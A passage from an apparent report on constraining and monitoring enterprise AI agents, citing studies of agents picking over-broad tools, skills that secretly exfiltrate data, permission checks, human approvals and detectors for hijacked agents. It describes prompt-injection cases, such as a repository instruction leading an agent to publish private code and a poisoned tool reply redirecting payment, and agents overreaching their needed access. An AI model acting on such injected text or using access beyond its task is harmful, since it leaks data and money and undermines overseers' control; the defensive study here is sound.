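The coding assistant with the older GitHub token had roughly 40 tools, 16 of which could write, but it needed only two to summarise one repository's open issues. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of how an attacker could use tools that a task doesn't need. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading that one public repository would have prevented this.

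Excess permissions are just as common in conventional software. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions.

An agent may also choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do the job. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of 11 models did this in more than 30% of 544 simulated scenarios, a figure from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario offered the model three narrow tools and three broad ones. Human reviewers and two language models checked that any of the six tools could complete the task alone. One of the two checking models, GPT-5.2, was also among the 11 tested. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the model had five turns.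 A run counted as over-privileged if the model called a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

Rates ranged from under 10% for three models, including GPT-5.2, to 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Models usually chose a broad tool after an error. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 more after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 more after two had failed. An agent that ignores a permission during testing may therefore use it when another system is down.

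Yang and colleagues built every scenario to tempt the agent to overreach when it had no need to, so the 30% figure does not show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. The rate also depended on the tools the model had been given, and would have been zero if the company had withheld the three broad ones.

An add-on can also lead an agent to use more access than its task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 public "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. One skill draws a graph of the user's work sessions, but it also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's command history. To find such cases, the researchers' program generates tasks for a skill, then replays each task with a suspicious action removed. If the task still succeeds, the action was unnecessary. The program confirmed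 unnecessary actions in 6,590 skills, or about 10%. It can also rewrite a skill so that such an action runs only when a task calls for it. In tests, this cut unnecessary actions by 88.56%, and every task still finished.

### How permissions accumulate and combine

An agent tends to gain access one reasonable request at a time, like the document assistant that gradually came to modify data. Each new permission lets a waiting task proceed, while removing one has no immediate benefit and might break something.

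Permissions also combine across agents. Suppose the company takes away the procurement agent's right to pay. The agent can still edit contracts, and the invoice-matching agent treats contract prices as correct. If the invoice-matching agent can approve invoices, a hijacked procurement agent could raise a contract price and get the overpayment approved.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way for a company to find links between its agents before an attacker does. The company draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can message each other. Everything an agent can reach by following the arrows counts towards its effective autonomy.

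Most agents in a large company would soon be connected, so Parisel keeps only the arrows that span enough of the organisation. For two actions, the score is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit of the company that contains both resources, and *F* ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. The whole company has depth 0 and a department has depth 1. So two actions in different departments score between 0.5 and 1, and two actions on separate systems in one department score between 0.125 and 0.25. Each arrow's score is the highest among the relevant pairs of actions, and the company chooses the threshold.

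With a threshold of 0.3, only links across departments would remain. If the procurement and invoice-matching agents both worked entirely within the finance department's systems, the company would miss the route to the overpayment. Because the score measures only distance, two actions on the same record score zero even if one reads it and the other deletes it. Parisel offers a theory and an illustrative example but has not measured how often such links cause harm.

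### One headset order under three designs

The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it a fixed role. An administrator decides once which permissions agents in a department, such as purchasing, should have. When an agent starts, the system looks up its department and grants all of those permissions without reading the task. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes an engineering agent that has to summarise one wiki page. The agent needs a single permission, but its role allows twelve other tools.

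The second design computes permissions when someone assigns a task. Before the agent starts work, a separate program, the task classifier, reads the office manager's request and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. Dangerous permissions require a higher probability than harmless ones. The system grants only the permissions that meet their threshold and that the role allows. A compromised agent cannot use the classifier to gain more permissions, because the classifier takes no input from the agent. However, someone who can alter the request can distort the classifier's estimates and get the agent any permission the role allows.

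In the third design, a gateway sends every tool call to the policy decision point, where the decision can depend on the recipient, the amount and what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that check where a value came from or the order of earlier calls. These systems all depend on an accurate description of what each call does. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service but keeps the same name and inputs, the system may keep approving its calls.

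The table traces the order for forty headsets, which has a limit of £1,600. As in Noyan's design, the permissions set for the task are general, such as "create a payment". The agent also receives the currency converter's poisoned reply, which contains an instruction to use a new bank account.

| Step | Fixed role | Permissions set for the task | Check at every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the March supplier's contract | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
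| Read another supplier's contract | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, because this order does not involve it |
| Put the new bank account in the contract | Allowed | Refused, because an order requires no editing | Refused |
| Pay £1,600 to the new account | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, because the account differs from the one in the contract |
| Pay £1,600 to the account in the contract | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
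| Pay again after a timeout | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, if the system recorded the first payment |
| Search the web because the supplier is out of stock | Allowed | Refused, because the request did not suggest a search | Referred to the manager |

The fixed role blocks none of these actions, because purchasing agents sometimes perform all of them. Setting permissions for the task blocks the contract change but allows the fraudulent payment, and it also blocks a sensible search. Only checking every call catches the wrong account, and only if someone has written a rule that compares the account with the contract.

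A company can use all three together. The role sets the outer limit, the classifier narrows it for each task, and the policy decision point checks the details. The policy decision point takes the most work because staff have to write and maintain its rules, and the agent also has to wait for each decision.

### When an old "allow" becomes unsafe

To save time, a system may store a decision and reuse it, but the policy may have changed in the meantime. Suppose the policy decision point allows the £1,600 payment at 14:00 and the finance system puts it in a queue. At 14:05, after a complaint about the supplier, purchasing lowers the limit for that supplier to £1,000. At 14:10, the program that processes the queue releases the payment because it is marked "allowed", even though it now exceeds the limit.

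*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. In its example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The program that submits the order compares the two numbers and, because they differ, rejects the order and requires a new decision. The policy stayed the same, but applying it to the new evidence gave the agent less authority.

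The comparison has to happen at the last point before the effect, which for the headsets is when the finance system releases the money, because an earlier check leaves time for the limit to change again. Shajari tested the method only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the receiving system commits a change.

An "allow" decision can also become outdated because an agent has already used it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item. It passes the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one, and together they buy two. A retry after a timeout can also buy a second item if the first purchase went through.

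The usual remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it. The system has to check the remaining quantity and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last item. Each purchase also keeps the same identifier if the agent retries, so the seller can recognise a repeat. This works well with ordinary software, but an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or switching to another tool, and then the new request no longer matches the old identifier.

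### Permissions computed from the task

To test the second design, Noyan had a language model write 600 requests for a fictional software company with six departments, based on the company's policy. A separate run of the model labelled each request with the permissions it needed, from a list of 15. In a sample of 60 requests, the labels agreed closely with a human reviewer's. The first version contained 46 cases in which a request needed a permission that the department's role, also written from the policy, did not include. Noyan revised the policy and the dataset together until three remained.

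A second paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), reports the performance test. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The baseline gave every task all 15 permissions. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points per task, and measured how much of that total each design removed.

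| What set the permissions | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role and task classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role, classifier and banned combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

Removing every permission would stop all work. With the role and classifier together, each task kept 4.85 points of permissions on average, of which only about 0.53 were excess. The classifier's main fault was withholding necessary permissions from nearly a quarter of the tasks, which would then fail or need a person to step in.

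Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should withhold needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary (a precision of at least 0.90). No setting met both conditions. A larger general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld needed permissions from fewer tasks (14%) at the same thresholds, but left 0.91 points of excess.

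The banned combinations were pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The bans added nothing when the classifier worked, so Noyan also tested them with the role alone, as if an attacker had bypassed the classifier. They reduced the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent would never have used both permissions, and the ban applied only because the role included both. Blocking the second permission only after the agent had used the first would avoid most of these errors, but Noyan did not test that.

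The dataset contained no malicious requests, and the company was synthetic. The 84.4% is therefore a reduction in what a hijacked agent could reach, and does not measure how many attacks would fail.

### Telling the agent what its tools can do

A company could also leave the tools in place and tell the agent how powerful each one is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios on eight models. In one condition, they ended each tool's description with a label such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another, they told the model to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. A third condition combined the two. As a control, they added irrelevant labels giving response times.

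The labels reduced early use of broad tools in every model that often made that mistake, and the irrelevant labels did not. The largest drop with labels alone was 19.3 percentage points, for Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows that model's results as shares of all scenarios.

| What the model was given | Broad tool before trying every narrow one | Broad tool only after trying them all | Finished without a broad tool | Finished by any means |
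|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 96.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 93.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 90.4% |

With labels alone, the model mostly delayed using the broad tools instead of avoiding them. Those later uses were also unnecessary, because every narrow tool would have worked on a second try. The instruction reduced broad tool use more than the labels did, probably because it told the model to retry. With both the labels and the instruction, the model still used a broad tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

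The drop in completed scenarios varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B completed 82.0% of scenarios without labels but only 45.2% with them, often because it called tools that did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broad tool. It usually stopped and reported the errors instead, so it finished only 19.9% of scenarios even without labels.

Training is another option. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer narrow tools, which cut its use of unnecessary broad tools from 64.9% to 27.0% with little effect on general ability. Ordinary safety training made another Qwen model refuse far more harmful requests, but its use of unnecessary broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Labels, instructions and training all leave the broad tools available, so a hijacked agent can still use them.

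### Asking a person

Some actions are risky enough that a person should approve each one. For the procurement agent, these might include changing a supplier's bank details, paying a new supplier and exceeding an order's limit. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that if misuse of some access can't be undone, a company should either ban that access or require approval for each use. They add that the approval request should be based on facts the system holds, such as the task and the exact permission, because a malicious instruction may control the agent's own explanation.

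*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people make such decisions. 113 people without a professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking an airport ride. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

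One group of participants had to approve or block each action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1% of the required ones. For a second group, a model reviewed each action first. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested actions. Participants then approved the unrequested actions 46.1% of the time. In this group, 96.9% of the required actions went ahead.

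A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions (39.6%), while completion of required actions remained high. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked.

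This group saw fewer prompts than the people asked to approve every action, an average of 10.9 versus 18, but approved a larger share of the unrequested actions it was asked about. So the number of prompts alone cannot explain the weaker protection. The comparison is imperfect because the group saw only the actions that its own rules referred to it. Its gap from the group with automated review also lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. A purchasing manager with real money at stake might be more careful than participants in a simulation.

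Frequent prompts also take time. Participants who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each action. At that speed, a manager would need about 40 minutes to review 300 calls. The 93% approval rate for one coding agent suggests that the manager would reject few of them.

The company can ask for approval less often without giving up control. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Approving the headset order could cover reading the contract, emailing the supplier and paying up to £1,600, and the agent would prompt again only if it needed something else. Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into narrow rules, such as one covering messages to a particular recipient.

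### When nobody can predict the task

The main objection to fitting permissions to the task is that nobody can list an agent's needs in advance. For example, the March supplier may be out of stock, which the agent discovers only after it starts. Noyan's results support the objection, since even a classifier trained on the same six departments withheld something necessary from about a fifth of the tasks.

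The agent's needs also depend on the route it takes. If it sent the contracts to an outside service to compare prices, it would need permission to disclose them, which it would not need if it compared the prices itself. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent should look for an adequate plan π whose required permissions *A*(π) fall within the permissions *G* it already has:

*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Only if no such plan exists should it ask for more.

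Parkinson and colleagues propose handling such requests with "elastic least privilege". The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily add others within limits its owner sets. Each added permission expires. Some combinations are never allowed, even if the baseline and the owner's limits would otherwise permit them. For example, an agent that has read untrusted text and sensitive data may not also send anything outside. This restriction still applies after the agent gives up a permission, because the model may still retain what it read.

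Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

ρ = *s* × Σ *h* *w*

Here *w* is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of three elements. It is 1.5 when one element is present and 3 when two are, and the system always refuses the third.

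In the worked example, a coding agent has already read public problem reports, which count as untrusted text. Reading a public repository's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access opens a channel to the outside, which raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for 14 minutes, then borrows write access for six, and uses 93 units in total. Borrowing both permissions for the full 20 minutes would have used 240.

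The same agent later follows a malicious instruction and borrows access to another private repository every minute. The cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the agent cannot borrow access to a ninth repository. The ceiling stops it when it tries to publish what it has read, but by then it has had access to eight private repositories. Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the idea and produced the numbers with a short simulation, so the results are not evidence that the method works.

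For the headset order, the baseline might include past orders, and the envelope might include every existing supplier's contract. If the March supplier had no stock, the agent could get temporary access to another existing supplier's contract without waiting for approval. A supplier new to the company would be outside the envelope, so the owner would have to decide whether to allow access. The owner no longer has to predict exactly what each task will need, but still has to choose sensible limits for all of them.

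The approach also fails if the agent has another way to reach the company's systems, such as a password stored inside a tool. It blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless someone grants an exception. A malicious instruction could make the agent spend the whole budget, which would delay other tasks. The agent can see the costs but may disregard them. The later experiment by Parkinson and colleagues suggests that information alone has little effect, although the models faced no penalty for ignoring its labels.

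### Permitted and still wrong

An action can violate a company's policy and still pass every check if the system that enforces the policy leaves part of it out. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send a summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. When the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail server accepts the credential and delivers the message. In the headset order, "pay the March supplier up to £1,600" could similarly be reduced to "create a payment". To prevent this, the company has to make sure that its credentials and checks allow only what the policy permits.

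Other wrong actions comply with the policy. Suppose the headsets cost £1,440 and the supplier's email adds a £90 charge for priority handling that nobody ordered. The agent pays £1,530. Its role allows payments, the task needs one, the account matches the contract and the amount is under the limit. If the manager had to approve the payment, they would see a familiar supplier and a plausible sum. The company could add a rule that compares each payment with the agreed price, but the supplier could deliver a cheaper model at that price and the payment would still pass.

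## Monitoring agents whose normal traffic is legitimate

After a payment passes every permission check, monitoring is the company's next chance to notice a problem. Conventional monitoring checks for failed logins, unknown devices and connections to strange addresses. These signs help catch a thief who uses a stolen token from another computer, as at Drift. A hijacked procurement agent would produce none of them, because it uses its own identity and its usual systems.

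*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on employees' computers, describes an agent and an ordinary program that run the same script and differ only in the remote service they contact. A detector that looks only at behaviour has to flag both or neither. The paper concludes that whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy, not behaviour. Identity doesn't help detect a hijacked sanctioned agent either, because the company approved that agent. The monitor needs a record of what someone asked the agent to do and what the agent had read before it acted.

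Organisations have the same trouble with human insiders. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) describes Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades. Routine monitoring did not catch him, and the FBI did only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Cloudflare likewise learned of its breach from Salesforce and Salesloft. A security team therefore needs a way to receive and act on outside warnings as well as its own alerts.

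### The record of one action

To explain the headset payment later, an investigator would need the records in this table. The details are invented.

| Record | Entry for the headset payment | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Office manager | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Agent identity | AG-014, with its model and configuration versions | Which agent acted, and in what state |
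| Task | Order 2291: 40 headsets, March supplier, up to £1,600 | Whether the payment was part of the job |
| Input sources | Manager's message, contract, two supplier emails, currency converter's reply | Where a false instruction could have come from |
| Tool call | Create payment: £1,440 to the account in the contract | What the agent requested |
| Authorisation decision | Allowed at 14:03 under policy version 12 | Which rule permitted it |
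| Data touched | One contract read, one payment record created | What could have leaked or changed |
| Result | Accepted, with a payment reference | Whether the money moved |

These records come from several systems, so each should carry the same task number. Otherwise the investigator has to match them by time, which is unreliable if the agent was handling several orders at once.

Many logging tools do not collect all of this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but less often include the permissions behind an action or the links between agents. A log might contain both the procurement agent's question and the spending-report agent's answer without linking the two.

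A company can collect records of an agent's activity inside the agent's program or at a gateway in front of its tools. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's monitoring system for coding agents, which collects them on employees' laptops instead. A small program reads the agents' local files and recovers the user's request, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and the results. Li and colleagues rejected a gateway partly because it would capture the calls without the request that led to them. But Uber's program runs once an hour, so an attack could be over before the records reach the security team.

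The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. They also recommend using several independent monitors to compare the agent's own reports with system logs. If the agent reports paying £1,440 and the finance system recorded £1,530, the difference warrants an alert. The model's written reasoning can help explain a decision, but Graves warns that it may not reflect the model's internal process.

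### Allowed calls in a suspicious order

Suppose the procurement agent has the broad standing access in its registry entry, and produces this log while ordering the headsets.

| Time | Call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:05 | Read the March supplier's contract | Allowed |
| 14:00:12 | Read a new supplier email | Allowed |
| 14:00:20 | Search all contracts for "bank details" | Allowed |
| 14:00:31 | Read 38 other suppliers' contracts | Allowed |
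| 14:00:58 | Email an attachment to an address it has never used before | Allowed |
| 14:01:10 | Pay the March supplier £1,440 | Allowed |

The agent had permission to make every call. But after reading the email, it collected contracts unrelated to the order and sent a file outside the company. It then paid for the headsets, so the manager saw a completed order and had no reason to complain.

The same log could also record legitimate activity. The manager might have asked the agent to order the headsets and to send all suppliers' bank details to the company's new auditor. Without a record of the task, an analyst could not tell the two cases apart.

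### Rules, baselines and the assigned task

A fixed rule flags a pattern that the security team already considers dangerous. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an agent reads many contracts and then emails a new address, which would catch the sequence above. Rules work well when the danger has a recognisable form. Uber uses a rule to find passwords and keys in employees' prompts before an agent sends the prompts to a model. It found 206 real credentials and raised six false alarms.

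Detection rules are much weaker against unexpected attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 employees and 23 software services, but no AI agents of the kind discussed here. Rules tuned to the company's normal activity detected 85% of attacks of the types that existed during tuning, but only 22% of attacks of types added later.

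A baseline of an agent's normal behaviour can catch some attacks that no rule covers. If the procurement agent normally reads one or two contracts per order, reading 39 for a single order will stand out. The baseline has to account for the time of day, because an agent that pays invoices overnight is busiest when the office is empty. In Canale's simulation, baselines for how much data each account moved at each hour caught 29 of 39 bulk thefts without adding false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts about nightly backups. Canale added the hourly baselines after seeing other methods miss these thefts, so they may do less well on new thefts.

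A baseline that is continually updated can miss gradual change. If staff give the procurement agent slightly more work each week, reading 39 contracts may eventually look normal, whether or not anyone approved the expansion. A fixed baseline would reveal the change but would also produce more false alarms as the job legitimately grew. The company could compare new activity with both last month's activity and activity at the last formal review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise logging every change to an agent's privileges and comparing its current objectives with the approved ones.

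Agents with varied work are even harder to monitor, because a new task can look like an attack. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested detectors on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that saw only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, scored 0.90 when its training and test sessions shared tasks, but 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks. A detector that could read the contents of calls dropped from 0.99 to 0.89. Splitting a general-purpose agent into several agents with narrower jobs should therefore make each agent's baseline more useful.

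Comparing actions with the assigned task avoids some of these problems, since an unusual action may be what someone requested. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the user's request with a knowledge base of supporting operations to work out which actions, targets and limits the request covers. The headset order would cover reading the March contract but not collecting other suppliers' bank details. On harmless runs, the method wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%).

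This comparison depends on a clearly defined task. "Deal with the supplier emails" could justify almost any call the procurement agent makes, and an overnight run may have only a general standing instruction. The method can also miss harm that falls within the task, such as the £90 priority charge, which a fixed rule on prices would catch. A company therefore has reason to combine the methods.

### Why most alerts can be false

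Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents make one million calls a day, of which 50 are malicious. The detector catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- True alerts: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, or about 48
- False alerts: 999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 47.5 / 1,047.5 ≈ 4.5%

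If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing the queue takes about 175 hours a day, or the work of 22 people. Catching every malicious call would add only two or three true alerts, but halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double the share of alerts that are real.

The company can also check whole tasks instead of single calls. Suppose the million calls belong to 40,000 tasks of 25 calls each, and the 50 malicious calls fall within 17 of those tasks. The table also includes an option that checks only 50,000 high-risk calls, such as payments and outgoing emails, 20 of which are malicious. The detector's error rates are the same for every option.

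| What the company does | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every call separately | 48 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| Scores every call, then groups alerts by task | 17 | 990 | 1.7% |
| Gives each whole task a single score | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| Scores only high-risk calls | 19 | 50 | 28% |

Grouping the alerts barely shortens the queue here, because the false alarms are scattered across different tasks. Grouping would help more if a single odd but harmless task often set off many alerts. Scoring whole tasks cuts the workload sharply, provided the detector is as accurate on tasks as on single calls. Checking only high-risk calls also cuts the workload, but leaves 30 malicious calls unchecked. Narrower permissions would also help. If the agent could read only the March contract, the repository would refuse the other 38 requests, and a burst of refusals is easy to spot.

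In Canale's simulation, rules that examined one event at a time found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A method that combined weak signals about each account and the accounts linked to it found 71% with 19 false alarms a day. The simulation had complete logs and reliable links between accounts, which a real company may lack.

Sorting findings by severity can also reduce the number that people have to review. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes rules that sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automated monitoring, a 43-fold reduction. The findings were operational failures, so this result does not show that the rules would pick out attacks.

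### What detector evaluations show

Evaluations from 2026 give very different results. The table reports attacks detected and harmless activity wrongly flagged.

| Evaluation | Data | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Uber's benchmark | 302 tasks | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 |
| Li and colleagues, public prompt injection benchmark | 93 tasks | 38 of 38 | 3 of 55 |
| Zavrak, first dataset | 4,402 sessions, a fifth of the tasks used for testing | 93% | 7% |
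| Zavrak, second dataset | 999 sessions, a fifth used for testing | 64% | 27% |
| Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* | 30 activity traces | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Yao and colleagues | 600 attack logs, mixed with 9,000 normal calls | 97% | 3.5% of legitimate steps, in a separate test |

Uber's detector raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 260 harmless tasks are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tasks would have a 7% chance of flagging none of the 260. Three competing detectors did much worse on the same tasks, each raising 30 to 40 false alarms and catching at most 17 attacks. Uber's detector caught only one of the five attacks that abused permissions, the category closest to a sanctioned agent misusing its standing access.

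Zavrak's figures are for the classifier XGBoost. At a 7% false-alarm rate, the 40,000 daily tasks in the illustration would produce about 2,800 false alerts a day. In a separate test with another model, Zavrak found that attacks that altered only a tool's input, such as by swapping one document for another, were the hardest to detect. The model detected 37% of them, compared with 87% of attacks that altered both inputs and results.

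Del Rosario trained a language model mostly on examples of attacks. In a test on 30 traces, 15 of them harmless, the model labelled ten of the harmless traces malicious and the other five "suspicious", so it cleared none of them. One of the harmless traces was a job that queried a database, generated a report and emailed it, which is ordinary work for a business agent. The model also labelled as "suspicious" an agent whose access gradually rose from reading to administration, which the test counted as a miss. With so few traces, the exact rates are very uncertain.

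Yao and colleagues' 97% measures how well their program determines whether prompt injection caused a harmful action that someone has already noticed. It is therefore better evidence about investigating attacks than about discovering them.

Other research compares detectors mainly on datasets built for the purpose. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns normal behaviour from an agent's past runs and beat five general-purpose models on its own benchmark. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models struggle to recognise abnormal runs, and that researchers lack datasets pairing normal runs with abnormal ones.

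The most useful field evidence comes from Uber, whose system ran for more than ten months, reached over 7,200 computers and processed more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be true and 49% false. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mainly by Uber's own security testers. The share of true alerts was far higher than the 4.5% in the illustration.

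However, the most common true alerts at Uber were for exposed credentials, not hijacked agents. The multi-stage attacks that Li and colleagues report detecting were exercises. They do not report how many real attacks the system missed, so its detection rate in production is unknown. The agents also ran on employees' laptops, and their work may differ greatly from that of a procurement agent with its own identity.

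*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that most sources on monitoring generative AI claim that their methods are used in production but don't evaluate the results. One product's supporting figure is that it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which doesn't show how many problems it found. None of the evaluations above measures how often a monitor catches a hijacked business agent in production.

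### Sorting alerts with another model

A company can have a language model review alerts before an analyst sees them. In Canale's simulation, this removed about 90% of false alarms but left between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks with no alert. In a safer arrangement, the highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when its stated confidence was at least 90%. With Google's Gemini 4, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In the first three simulations, analysts still received alerts for all 25 attacks left to the model's judgement, but in three more they received none for four of the 23.

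*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,247 security alerts and found that they often dismissed attacks when their searches returned no records. An improved system that withheld judgment on attacks with no records missed only seven of 225. A company should ask a person when a search returns nothing, since the logs may be incomplete.

### Responding to an alert

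Suppose an analyst opens the alert about the 39 contracts at 14:10. The attachment has already been sent, but the agent could still send more data or make a fraudulent payment. The analyst blocks the agent's outgoing email, limits its contract access and holds new payments until a person approves them. If the agent keeps acting outside its task, or someone may have stolen its token, the analyst suspends it completely and starts the revocation steps.

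The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatic restrictions for unexpected behaviour. Speed matters because an export like the one at Cloudflare can take only three minutes. But most alerts may be false, and stopping the procurement agent each time would leave suppliers unpaid. The company can automate a short hold on one payment more safely than a full suspension, because the hold is easy to reverse.

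Before anyone restarts the agent, the team copies its memory, configuration, input emails and tool responses to storage the agent cannot edit, because restarting could erase the instruction that caused the incident. The team also asks outside vendors to keep their logs.

The team then lists the affected data, starting from when the agent first read the suspicious email, not from the alert. All 39 contracts may have leaked, so the company may need to warn those suppliers and watch for false changes to their bank details. AgentTracer could help find the email. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it located the malicious text in 94% of attacks and recovered about 90% of the attack steps. Two general-purpose agents working from the raw logs recovered less than half of the steps. AgentTracer can still miss steps, so an investigator should also check the agent's other calls from that period.

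Other agents may have acted on the compromised agent's work. The invoice-matching agent, for example, could keep approving overpayments based on an altered contract after the team suspended the procurement agent. Graves similarly argues that intelligence agencies that find an unreliable AI system must reassess the judgements it influenced as well as repair it. Here, the team would review approvals based on the altered contract and check whether another agent had saved the malicious instruction.

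Meanwhile, purchasing staff pay urgent invoices under their own accounts. They need access to make the payments and a list of due invoices that does not depend on the agent. The company should practise this before an incident. Starting a second copy of the agent would be risky, because it could read the same email and follow the same instruction.

The agent can return to service once the team has found how the instruction got in, removed it from the mailbox and memory, replaced any exposed credentials, and narrowed the access that made the theft possible. Restoring an earlier version may undo a bad change, but that version could have the same weakness. The team can replay the saved email in a test environment before giving back access in stages. The agent might first read contracts, then place orders with approval, and only later pay recurring invoices without approval. The sponsor and the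 security team should make this decision together. If they never find the cause, a person should keep releasing the agent's payments.

### Log volume and employee privacy

Complete records take up a lot of space. For example, a million calls a day at 10 kilobytes each would produce 10 gigabytes a day, or about four terabytes over the 13 months for which Uber keeps its records. Storing everything the model read on each call would take much more, but much of that text would be repeated, so the company could store each contract version once and refer to it by an identifier in later log entries. Keeping only a random sample of calls would also save space, but the sample might omit the email that explains an incident.

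The records can also expose employees. A manager's conversation with an agent might mention a colleague's illness or a complaint about their boss. Uber removes secrets from stored records where possible, encrypts data in transit and gives access only to security staff. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment. These measures also protect the company, since logs containing passwords would be as useful to an attacker as the support cases stolen through Drift.

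Collecting only metadata would be more private, but Zavrak's metadata-only detector did little better than guessing on unfamiliar tasks. A company could compromise by keeping the contents of prompts and documents for less time than the record of calls, and letting analysts open those contents only when investigating an alert. It would still have to keep the contents long enough to investigate an attack discovered late. The Drift break-in began about five months before the thefts, so a company that deleted contents after 30 days could lose the evidence of how a similar attack began.

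## What governance frameworks recommend

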